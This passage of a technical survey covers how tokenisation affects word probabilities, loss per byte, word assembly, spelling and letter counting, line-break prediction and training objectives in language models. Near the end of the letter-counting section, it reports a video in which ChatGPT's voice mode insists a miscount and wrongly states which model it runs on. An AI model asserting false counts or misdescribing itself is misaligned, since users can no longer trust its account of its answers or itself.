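p(w | past) = p(tokens of w | past) × B(past + w) / B(past)

Multiplying by B(past + w) removes continuations such as "farmer" from the probability of "farm". Dividing by B(past) is necessary because anyone asking for the next word already knows that "old" has ended and won't turn into "older".

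In an example calculation with invented numbers, the model gives " farm" a probability of 0.020 after "The old", and B is 0.96. After " farm", it gives "er" 0.45, "house" 0.25, and all tokens that start a new word a combined 0.30.

| Word | Product of its tokens | B after the word | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| farm | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.0063 |
| farmer | 0.020 × 0.45 = 0.009 | 0.80 | 0.0075 |
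| farmhouse | 0.020 × 0.25 = 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.0050 |

The uncorrected value for "farm" is more than three times too high. The uncorrected values also add up to 0.034, although everything that starts with " farm" has a total probability of only 0.020. After the correction, "farmer" is more likely than "farm".

The correction requires no extra run of the model, which has already computed a distribution after every token. But a researcher must decide what counts as a word, for instance whether the "'s" in "farm's" starts a new one. Tokenisers that mark the ends of words, like the one Sennrich and colleagues built, mostly avoid the problem.

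### What the correction changed in studies of reading

Psycholinguists use these probabilities to study reading. They calculate a word's surprisal, −log p(word | past), and test whether people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. Many recent studies used the uncorrected values.

Pimentel and Meister repeated this kind of analysis on four datasets of English reading times, using GPT-2 and Pythia models. Corrected surprisal predicted reading times slightly better than uncorrected surprisal. The gain was statistically significant for only a few individual models, but it was consistent when they analysed all the models together. As earlier work had found, surprisal from larger models predicted reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones, even after the correction. In a separate analysis of word lengths, the correction weakened the correlation between a word's length and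 its surprisal, and a word's frequency remained the best predictor of its length.

Oh and Schuler found that the correction made the fit to reading times slightly worse on two collections of texts that Pimentel and Meister also used. They suspect that the two teams' statistical models differed in which other predictors they included. Their results also did not change the earlier finding about model size.

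The correction mattered more for garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation that a later word overturns. In one example, readers take "the room" as the object of "left" until the verb "turned" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. Language models assign a high probability to a comma after "room", and the correction moves the surprise at the missing comma from "turned" to "room". This reduced the models' predicted slowdown on the two words after "turned". Models were already known to predict too little difficulty in such sentences, so the correction worsened the mismatch with human readers.

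### A perfect model would be indifferent to the tokeniser

The word-boundary problem is a mistake in how researchers read a model's output. Lesci and colleagues study what they call tokenisation bias, an effect on the model itself. They ask how much having "hello" as a token in the vocabulary raises the probability that a trained model gives to those characters.

They prove that a perfect model would have no such bias. A tokeniser turns each string of characters into exactly one sequence of tokens, so a perfect model gives that sequence the true probability of the string. The probability of "hello" in some context is the total probability of all texts that begin with the context followed by "hello", divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the context. Both totals depend only on the text, so the result is the same for every tokeniser.

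An untrained model is far from this. If it spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, a one-token string gets probability 1/32,000 and a two-token string gets 1/32,000². Their log-probabilities differ by log 32,000, or about 10.4 nats.

Measuring the bias in a trained model is harder. Strings inside the vocabulary are more frequent than those outside it, so comparing the two groups would mix up the effects of frequency and tokenisation. Training a second model without each token would take too much compute. Lesci and colleagues instead used the fact that BPE adds tokens one at a time and stops at an arbitrary size. They built a vocabulary of 320,000 tokens and cut it off at a smaller size, usually 32,000, so they knew which tokens would have come next. Strings just inside the cutoff should be much like strings just outside it, except that only those inside are single tokens.

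The researchers took a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff and fitted a line with a jump in it:

average log probability of a string = a + b × rank + ψ × (1 if the string is a token, otherwise 0)

The jump, ψ, is the estimated bias. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study policies that apply only above some threshold.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings that were tokens and −10.60 for those that were not. The difference of 2.88 nats means a string got about 17 times more probability if it was a token. In a model with 850 million parameters, this bias toward tokens was about 1 nat, or 2.7 times. Models with 340 million parameters had a similar bias, so the bias did not keep shrinking with size across this range. The log probability of strings that were not tokens also varied more between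 contexts.

A perfect model would have no bias, so any bias is a sign of imperfect prediction. The size of the bias also sets a lower limit on the error, because the true probability of a string does not depend on the tokeniser. If having the token changes the average log probability by 2.88 nats, the model must be wrong by at least 1.44 nats on average, either with the token or without it. A bias of zero would not show that a model was perfect, because the model could be equally wrong in both cases.

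The bias fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps, then slowly grew even as the model's overall loss kept falling. This may be because strings near the cutoff are rare, so a model can improve overall while its predictions for those strings become more dependent on the tokeniser.

These models are small and were trained on English text, so the size of the bias in current large models is unknown. But if a model gives one surname a higher probability than another, part of the difference may be due to only one of them being a single token.

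### Loss per token and loss per byte

In the earlier example, predicting "The perplexing cat sat on the mat." after its first word cost 21.86 nats, or 31.5 bits. The predicted part is 31 bytes long. Suppose three models give this text exactly the same probability but use different tokenisers:

| How the tokeniser cuts the text | Predictions | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perplex" and "ing" separate | 8 | 3.94 | 1.02 |
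| "perplexing" as one token | 7 | 4.51 | 1.02 |
| Single bytes | 31 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The models predict the text equally well, but the loss per token differs by more than a factor of four. Dividing by the number of bytes removes this distortion, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokeniser:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that models predicting written descriptions of molecules had the lowest loss per token with a notation called SELFIES. But SELFIES needs about 155 tokens for a molecule, while the older notation SMILES needs 47, so the loss per molecule was higher with SELFIES.

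Many papers call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic", but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model that gives each of V tokens the same probability has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises this loss but splits the same text into fewer tokens. On English web text, the untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 had the lowest loss per byte. The differences between these models came from the tokeniser, which had already given common strings their own tokens and so a higher probability.

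They prove that no measure can have all three of these properties:

- only the true distribution gets the best expected score;
- two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score;
- untrained models get the same score with every tokeniser.

Loss per token lacks the second and third properties, while loss per byte lacks only the third. Lacking the third is acceptable when comparing how well whole systems predict text, because untrained models with different tokenisers do make different predictions.

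A lower loss per byte doesn't necessarily mean better answers. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models that differed mainly in their tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 of them on four benchmarks and found only weak correlations between loss per byte and score, from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics. If a lower loss reliably meant a better score, the correlations would be strongly negative.

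Part of the reason is that loss depends on things that don't affect a test score. In a multiple-choice test, the loss on the correct answer depends partly on how likely the model is to answer with any of the listed options, while accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest probability. Across 49 released models, most of the difference in loss between tokenisers came from how likely the models were to use the expected format, not from how they chose between the options.

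### Longer and shorter tokens

Some tokenisers now produce tokens that span several words. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) runs ordinary BPE until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, then allows merges across spaces. This reduces "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." from 13 tokens under ordinary BPE to 7.

When "in" is its own token, a model can predict it without distinguishing a context that leads to "in the long run" from one that leads to "in the morning". But if each phrase is a single token, the model has to distinguish those contexts before the phrase starts. The next-token partition, which groups situations by the tokens they allow, therefore also depends on the tokeniser.

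Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same amount of computation. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% over 30 tasks, against 39.8% for the BPE model, and used 27% less computation when generating text. Each of its tokens covered more text, so it was also trained on more text. Its largest gains were on multiple-choice tests. On two trivia tests where the model had to write the answer, the two models' scores differed by less than one percentage point. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, the SuperBPE model scored lower, at 70.6% against 77.0%. Some of the average gain may therefore come from better handling of the multiple-choice format rather than from more knowledge.

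Byte-level models do without a learned vocabulary. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that they have consistently been hard to train as efficiently as subword models. *Bolmo* (2025) avoids much of this inefficiency by converting trained subword models into byte-level ones. The converted models perform about as well as leading subword models across various tasks.

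The byte models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had a lower loss per byte than subword models with the same number of parameters, but a higher loss than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. A byte model makes about four times as many predictions for the same text, so it does more computation with each parameter. Running the subword models' layers four times closed most of the gap between models of equal size. The byte models' advantage therefore seems to come largely from the extra computation.

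The byte models were far better at manipulating the letters in words. At a billion parameters, they scored 99.6% on a test of this, against 76.4% for the subword model. But when the billion-parameter byte model copied strings of English words without spaces, its middle layers attended mainly to a few positions near the ends of words, where it had apparently combined the bytes into word-like units.

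## What models represent about words, letters and layout

Subword models also have to assemble words, because the tokeniser splits many words into pieces that mean little on their own. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out that Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". The same tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

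In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai (2025) applied three generations of GPT tokenisers to common words in 41 languages. About a third of the English words were split into multiple tokens, as were most words in every other language. The tokens carry some meaning, since words that share a token are more alike in meaning than words that share an equally long string of letters. But tokens can also be misleading, as when the French word "lapin" (rabbit) is split into "lap" and "in", which are also tokens in English.

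To predict what follows "northeastern", a model must use the whole word, even if the last token it received is only "astern". Next-token training therefore rewards detokenization, in which a model combines a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word.

### From pieces to words

Causal attention prevents the token "n" from using information from the later token "astern", so the model can identify the word with certainty only at its last token. There, attention in the early layers gathers information from the earlier tokens, and the MLPs turn the combined information into a representation of the word.

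Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this account mainly on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They first checked whether its hidden states distinguish real words from nonsense made by shuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier did little better than chance at the last token in the first few layers, but reached 89% accuracy there by layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words.

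The researchers used patching to test whether one hidden state can stand in for a whole word. They asked the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the hidden state of its last token, taken from another text. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word 64% of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 77.4% of words, it succeeded with a state from at least one layer.

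Kaplan and colleagues suggest that when a word fails the test, the model may have no single representation of it. But the test also requires the model to spell out the word from an unfamiliar kind of input, which could cause some of the failures.

The team also split words that normally form one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, in more than 80% of cases, the hidden state at the last piece was closer to the input vector for the intact word than to that of any other token. When typos caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

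To test the role of the MLPs, researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs that already resembled the whole word. These outputs came from only about 5% of the layers, but deleting them cut the share of recoverable words from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. The model also uses the assembled word to answer questions. In a similar test with split country names, accuracy at naming capitals fell from 88% to 41%, but only to 74% after random deletions.

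### What happens to the pieces

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers, both for that token and for the earlier ones in the word. This drop, which the researchers call erasure, also occurred at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

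The patching test shows that the information is still present, although the word suggests otherwise. Kaplan and colleagues used the same model, and it could usually write out every piece in order from a single hidden state in the affected layers. That state must therefore encode the identity of the pieces in a form that a linear probe does not pick up.

Feucht and colleagues also used erasure to search for sequences that a model treats as units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, though the list also included phrases such as "gold medalists". The search missed most of the multi-token words in the articles, so erasure is only a rough sign that a model has assembled a word.

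### Separating attention from the MLP

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the two steps with pairs of artificially split words. They measured success by how closely the last piece's hidden state, near the end of the network, matched the intact word's. In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" scored 0.91, while "err" + "or" scored 0.48.

Both words end in the same token, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first token. The researchers took the attention output at the last token of the successful word, in the model's second layer, and copied it into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a full representation of the successful word. The same operation on ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only about 6%.

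Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output from the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP step as looking up a word in an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter disagree, because when they scaled the MLP's output up or down, the quality of the result changed gradually. This is weak evidence against a lookup, since scaling a looked-up vector could also have a gradual effect.

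Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested used the same two steps. Models whose attention uses the distance between tokens needed one to five layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

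When a model fails to assemble a word from its tokens, its predictions change. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicted much the same continuations as after the intact word "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens, because they needed the intact word for comparison. Rare names and technical terms usually have no single-token form. The patching test covers such words, but it failed for more than a fifth of them.

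### One token too early

These results affect where to put a probe. Suppose a researcher probes the hidden state at "Space" to find out whether a model represents the Space Needle as being in Seattle. The text could still continue with "Station" or "Jam", so the probe will probably find nothing about Seattle, even if the information is easy to read one token later. Feucht and colleagues add that context sometimes identifies an entity before its name is complete, so a model may already represent the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff".

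A researcher who wants to find a word's individual pieces may no longer be able to do so with a linear probe at the end of the word.

### How spelling gets in

Letters are not part of the model's input. The model receives only the identity of each token, and nothing in the identity of "cat" indicates that the word begins with "c". A model can learn spelling only to the extent that spelling helps it predict text, as it does with rhymes, typos and names spelled out letter by letter.

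A tokeniser can split the same word in different ways. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) give the example of "dictionary", which is a single GPT token after a space but becomes "d" + "ictionary" without one. The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d" + "icion" + "ary". They estimate that a long word, with all its forms and misspellings, has more than 200 different tokenisations in a large corpus. A model could learn separately that each of these means the same thing, but learning how the word is spelled would help it recognise them all.

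To test the idea, they trained simple word vectors on text with some words randomly re-split. With 5% of words re-split, a probe for letters scored 66.0, up from 63.2. With half re-split, the score fell to 62.3, perhaps because there were then fewer examples of each token to train on.

Kaushal and Mahowald also used probes to predict, from the input vectors of full language models, whether a token contains a given letter. They reported a score of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. But Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that this figure seems to apply only to the letter "z". Across all letters, with tokens matched for length, they measured accuracies of 84.0% for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2, where guessing would give 50%.

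Some of this accuracy comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe can often guess that a word contains a "y" by detecting that it is an adverb. When Sato and Sasano removed endings such as "-ly" and "-ed" from the training text of a small model, the probe's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%.

A model can also learn about letters from how the tokeniser splits words. Sato and Sasano trained a model on words split into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 80.3% on pieces from inside a word but 50.1% on pieces that begin one. They explain that English spelling limits which letters can follow the previous piece, so the model learns something about a piece's letters by learning to predict it.

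The probe detected some letter information even after every letter in the training text was replaced with a random one. It scored 58.2%, because the merge rules of byte-pair encoding make some letters more likely than others to meet at the boundary between two tokens. With whole words as tokens, the score fell to 50.0%.

*Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) built spelling into a model's input vectors before training, and this made no significant difference to how the training converged. Explicit knowledge of spelling may do little to reduce the loss, or models may quickly learn whatever spelling they need.

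### Stored letters and letters on request

Models can nevertheless spell well. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four open models three examples of spelled-out words and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B got 94.4% exactly right, and Amber 6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, got 58.9%.

Yet the input vectors did not seem to contain the full spelling. In three of the models, a probe on these vectors identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did worse with each later letter. Probes on the upper layers recovered every letter almost perfectly. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the later layers reconstruct the spelling. However, they probed the upper layers just before the model wrote each letter, so those probes may have detected the letter it was about to write.

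In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) distinguished the character information a model stores with a word from what appears when someone asks about the word's spelling. They probed 16 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, first at the word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question about spelling, and then at the end of a prompt such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. They counted only accuracy above a baseline that used simple properties of the word, such as its length.

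About 70% of the letter information at the word's own tokens was already in the input vectors, and the total did not reliably grow with model size. The question added a second signal in the later layers, and that signal grew with model size. The table gives the probe's accuracy above the baseline for a word's last letter.

| Model | At the word, no question asked | At the answer position |
|---|---|---|
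| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Most of the difference between the models appears only after the question, so probing only the answer position might make the larger model seem much better at storing spelling. The probes can't show whether the later layers compute the letter or just put stored information into a more readable form.

### Counting letters

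Counting letters is harder for models than spelling, and it is also harder to probe. In the first version of their test, Acharya and colleagues could read letter counts above the baseline in only 2 of the 16 models. Words with high counts were mostly long, so length alone often predicted the count. When they chose examples that removed this and similar shortcuts, they could read the counts in 14 models.

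Models' own answers about letters can still be poor. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families counted letters about as well as random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, typically 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

Giving a model each token's spelling directly helps with some tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added information about a token's letters to its input vector and improved letter counting by 14.8%. But the models still couldn't reverse a word and wrote it forwards instead.

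These are mostly small models, far weaker than the best current systems, about which there is less evidence. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested 11 combinations of model and mode on tasks such as counting letters and recognising palindromes. It found that turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering, did not always help.

Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a widely shared example from September 2026. In a video, ChatGPT's voice mode spells "seventeen" correctly, letter by letter, but insists that it contains three e's. This shows that a model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The assistant said it was running on GPT-6, but Landymore reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, it was using an older model called GPT-Live-1. The video is therefore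 weak evidence about GPT-6.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Models rarely need to count the r's in "strawberry" to predict ordinary text, but counting the characters in a line often helps. Many emails, court rulings and code files have a fixed maximum line width, and the model must predict each line break as a token.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) illustrates this with the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters. The first line ends after "our", at 34 characters, because "fathers" and the space before it would bring it to 42. The second line, "fathers brought forth on this continent," is exactly 40 characters. A reader can work out from these two lines that the limit is 40 or 41. The third line has reached 39 characters at "and", so "dedicated" won't fit and the next token should be a line break.

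With about 4.8 characters per token, a line break comes roughly once every eight tokens. A model that represented only this frequency would incur about 0.38 nats of loss per token from uncertainty about where the breaks fall. If 1% of the training text were wrapped like this, predicting the breaks perfectly would reduce the average loss by up to about 0.0038 nats per token, about as much as tracking British or American spelling in the earlier example.

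Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting the breaks reliably. It does so in three steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break. Similar heads measure the width of earlier lines and store it at the line-break tokens.
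2. Other heads compare the current count with the width and estimate how many characters remain.
3. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word, and predict a break if the word won't fit.

The hidden state represents the character count along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe can still predict the count very accurately after the early layers (R² of 0.985), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the representation is a straight line. The curve lets the model keep neighbouring counts distinct without using very large numbers. It also lets an attention head rotate the character-count curve to line up with the curve for line width, so that the head responds when the count and the width are nearly equal.

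Two experiments confirmed that the model uses this representation. Removing the dimensions that encode the count greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on the loss for other tokens. Substituting a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The researchers also disrupted the count by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose. In files that record changes to code, these characters can mark a new place to start counting. Some of the counting heads attended to the inserted "@@" as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Most of the other 180 or so character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

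Gurnee and colleagues first used probes and interventions but made little progress. They didn't yet distinguish line width from character count, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line-break tokens. They found the right quantities after using a method that extracts features without researchers having to specify them in advance. A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

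### Tokens that training rarely used

A token can be in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in the training text. In the small corpus used earlier to illustrate byte-pair encoding, "es" is a token but is always merged into "est", so a model trained on that corpus would never receive it. In practice, this can also happen when developers build the tokeniser from different text than they train the model on.

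Training treats the two vectors of such a token differently. The input vector gets no gradient, because no prediction ever depends on it, and it stays near its random starting value. The output vector does change, since the model gives every token some probability at every position. For a token v with output vector E and predicted probability q(v), the gradient at a position with final hidden state h is:

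gradient for E = (q(v) − 1) × h if v is the true next token, and q(v) × h otherwise

A token that is never the right answer only ever gets the second kind of update, which lowers its score in similar contexts. The model learns not to produce the token, but not what it means. (Some models use the same vector for input and output, in which case these updates change the input vector too.)

If a user later types a word that the tokeniser splits into "y" and "es", the layers receive a vector they have never processed. Busigin and Pinter cite a 2024 study by Land and Bartolo that found such under-trained tokens can lead to anomalous outputs. A failed probe on one of these tokens doesn't mean that the model has no representation of the word, because the model may represent the word well when a different spelling or a leading space produces better-trained tokens.

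## What changes when the prediction target changes

A language model's representations could reflect its training target, its architecture or the text it learned from. To isolate the effect of the target, researchers train the same network on the same text with different targets and compare the hidden states.

### One network, three targets

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) ran an early controlled comparison of training targets in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained six-layer transformers on the same sentences, from the same starting parameters, with three different targets. One model predicted the next token. Another restored missing tokens from the text on both sides, which is called masked prediction and is BERT's objective. The third encoded English sentences for a second network that translated them.

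For masked prediction, the researchers picked 15% of the tokens as targets. They replaced most of these with a mask marker, swapped a tenth for random tokens and left another tenth unchanged. The model therefore couldn't assume that a visible token was correct, and it sometimes had to predict a token that was already in its input.

Their main measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about a token:

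information = H(token) − H(token | hidden state)

It is hard to calculate directly how much information a hidden state carries about its token, because hidden states are continuous vectors. The researchers collected hidden states from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters, and used the cluster in place of the exact vector. If a cluster contains only occurrences of "was", it identifies the token. If it mixes "was", "is" and "were", some information about the token is missing.

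In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one rose. At "cat" in "The perplexing cat sat", the early layers would mostly encode "cat" and the later layers would mostly encode what might follow it. The masked model also lost information about the current token at first, but recovered it in the top two layers, where it had to output that token. The translation encoder lost much less of this information, since the second network needed it to translate the words.

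A separate test gave similar results. For 100 words, the researchers found the nearest neighbours of each hidden state and counted how many shared properties such as the preceding or following token. In the next-token model's higher layers, fewer neighbours shared the preceding token and more shared the following one. The model also built up grammatical information about how a word combined with the text to its left, then dropped that information as it formed predictions about the text to the right.

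Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the final hidden state of a next-token transformer almost surely still determines the whole prompt, so the "lost" information hasn't been erased. But a different property now determines whether two states lie close together.

Voita and colleagues also compared whole models by finding strongly correlated linear combinations of two models' hidden states. Models with different objectives differed far more than models trained on the same objective from different random starting parameters, so the gap reflects more than ordinary variation between training runs. The masked model and the translation encoder were more similar to each other than to the next-token model. The first two both had access to the whole sentence and needed to keep track of the current word.

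The objective also affects a model's weights. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, studied the matrix W that determines how strongly position i attends to position j, before normalisation:

attention score = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

In masked training, "cat" can help restore "sat" and "sat" can help restore "cat", so each pair of tokens updates W in both directions. This makes W more symmetric, so swapping the two positions changes the score less. In next-token training, only the earlier token can help predict the later one, and a few columns of W grow unusually large. Saponati and colleagues derived both effects mathematically and found them across families of released models, including BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. When they started masked models with symmetric matrices, the models learned faster and performed better.

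### Masked and next-token models at larger scale

Masked models have a different target from next-token models, and they can also use the text after a gap. This extra context changes what they need to work out. To restore "sat" in "The perplexing cat ___ on the mat", a masked model can use "on the mat", so it has less need to predict the verb from "cat" alone.

Masked models also make fewer scored predictions. With 40% of tokens masked, 1,000 tokens of text yield about 400 predictions, compared with 999 for next-token training. If only masked positions count towards the loss, no prediction is scored at the visible tokens. Training then shapes the hidden states at those tokens only through errors at masked positions, which affect them through attention or through the parameters that all positions share. In a next-token model, nearly every hidden state has to support a prediction.

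*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compares masked and next-token models using the Ettin models, which come in pairs with 17 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to two trillion tokens. The models in each pair had the same size, data and training recipe, and differed only in their objective and in whether attention could reach later tokens. Masked models were better at classification and at finding relevant documents. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while a next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2. Next-token models were better on average at generative tasks, but masked models sometimes did better on those closer to classification. At 400 million parameters, for example, the masked model scored 35.6 on a set of science questions and the next-token model scored 33.6.

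Weller and colleagues also compared which pronouns the models chose in sentences about people's jobs. Both masked and next-token models favoured male pronouns, but the masked models chose gender-neutral ones much more often. The team attributes this difference to the training objective. Part of it may come from the test, though, because the masked models filled a gap while the next-token models scored complete sentences.

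*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) reports another matched comparison, using 38 models of up to 1 billion parameters. Masked models were again generally better at text classification, and also at answering questions about a passage. But next-token models did about as well or better at labelling individual words, such as names. They also learned faster, leading on classification and question answering for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 training steps. This would be expected if scoring every token supplies more signal early on.

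The researchers fine-tuned all these models with bidirectional attention. The next-token models had never used later text before and had at most 1,000 steps to adapt, so some of their disadvantage may come from the change in attention rather than from poorer representations.

### Changing the objective partway through

The two teams disagree about whether to combine objectives. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that training with next-token prediction for the first quarter of the steps and masked prediction for the rest reliably beat training with masked prediction alone. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished masked models, switching them to next-token prediction for a while and then back to masked prediction.

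Weller and colleagues converted their finished next-token models to masked prediction by training them on another 50 billion tokens, but the converted models still did worse than models trained with masking throughout. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 41.4 on document retrieval, compared with 42.2 for the original masked model. Conversion hardly improved classification. Weller and colleagues suggest that the other team got its result because it trained on only 100 billion tokens, at which point the faster start of next-token training still matters.

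The second objective also covered different shares of all training, only a few percent in the Ettin experiment and up to three quarters in the other team's. Both results make sense if a model can benefit from early next-token training but needs a long time to reorganise afterwards.

Diffusion language models show a similar effect. They learn to restore a whole sequence from a corrupted version, and they generate text by refining all of it over several steps. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 learned by next-token prediction, LLaDA learned by diffusion from the start, and Dream started from Qwen2.5's parameters and then learned by diffusion.

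In LLaDA, hidden states barely changed direction through the first 13 or so layers, and removing 6 of its 32 layers left it with 94% of its score on school mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5, hidden states changed at every depth, and removing four layers left it with only 42% of its score. Dream looked much more like Qwen2.5 than LLaDA, even though its most recent objective was diffusion. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 come from different developers and differ in more than their objective, so the comparison can't establish that diffusion made LLaDA's early layers redundant. But Dream shows that a model can keep the organisation it acquired under an earlier objective.

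### Prediction against correction

Masked and next-token models both predict text. A May 2026 study changed the target more radically. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained small GPT-style models, with two hidden layers each, on an artificial language. One model predicted the next token, one learned from corrective labels to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and one did both. (The researchers also trained a model on rewards as a control.)

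To compare two models, the team measured how far apart each model placed every pair of sentences, then correlated the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 would mean both models arranged the sentences the same way.

| Models compared | Hidden layer 1 | Hidden layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and feedback | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Combined and prediction | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Combined and feedback | 0.36 | 0.54 |

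The prediction and feedback models had almost nothing in common by this measure, although both had learned their tasks well. The prediction model produced valid new sentences 91% of the time, and the feedback model judged grammar perfectly. The combined model did well at both tasks, so the two ways of arranging sentences were compatible.

Yang and colleagues caution that the objectives also required different training inputs, so the low correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Comparing prediction models trained from different random starting parameters would show how much of the gap could come from those parameters alone. The feedback task also lets a model discard nearly everything about a sentence except whether it is grammatical, whereas a model that predicts each token has to represent which words are likely to come next.

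### Several future tokens at once

Instead of replacing the next token as a target, developers can add to it. In multi-token prediction, extra output heads use the same hidden state to predict tokens further ahead. The process from earlier that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit illustrates what this requires of the hidden state:

| Seen so far | Next bit is 0 | Bit after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|
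| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1 |

After "10", the next bit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The bit after that is the fixed 1 or the random bit, respectively, so it is 0 with probability 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A model that predicts only the next bit can use the same final hidden state in all three situations, but one that also predicts the bit after next must keep them distinct.

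Unlike a model that predicts future tokens jointly, a model that predicts each one separately can still drop information that affects only which tokens occur together. Hu and colleagues' texts beginning with D and S illustrate this.

Adding prediction targets can also make a model worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Predicting one additional token raised the loss on the next token by about 0.035 nats, presumably because the extra information takes up limited capacity.

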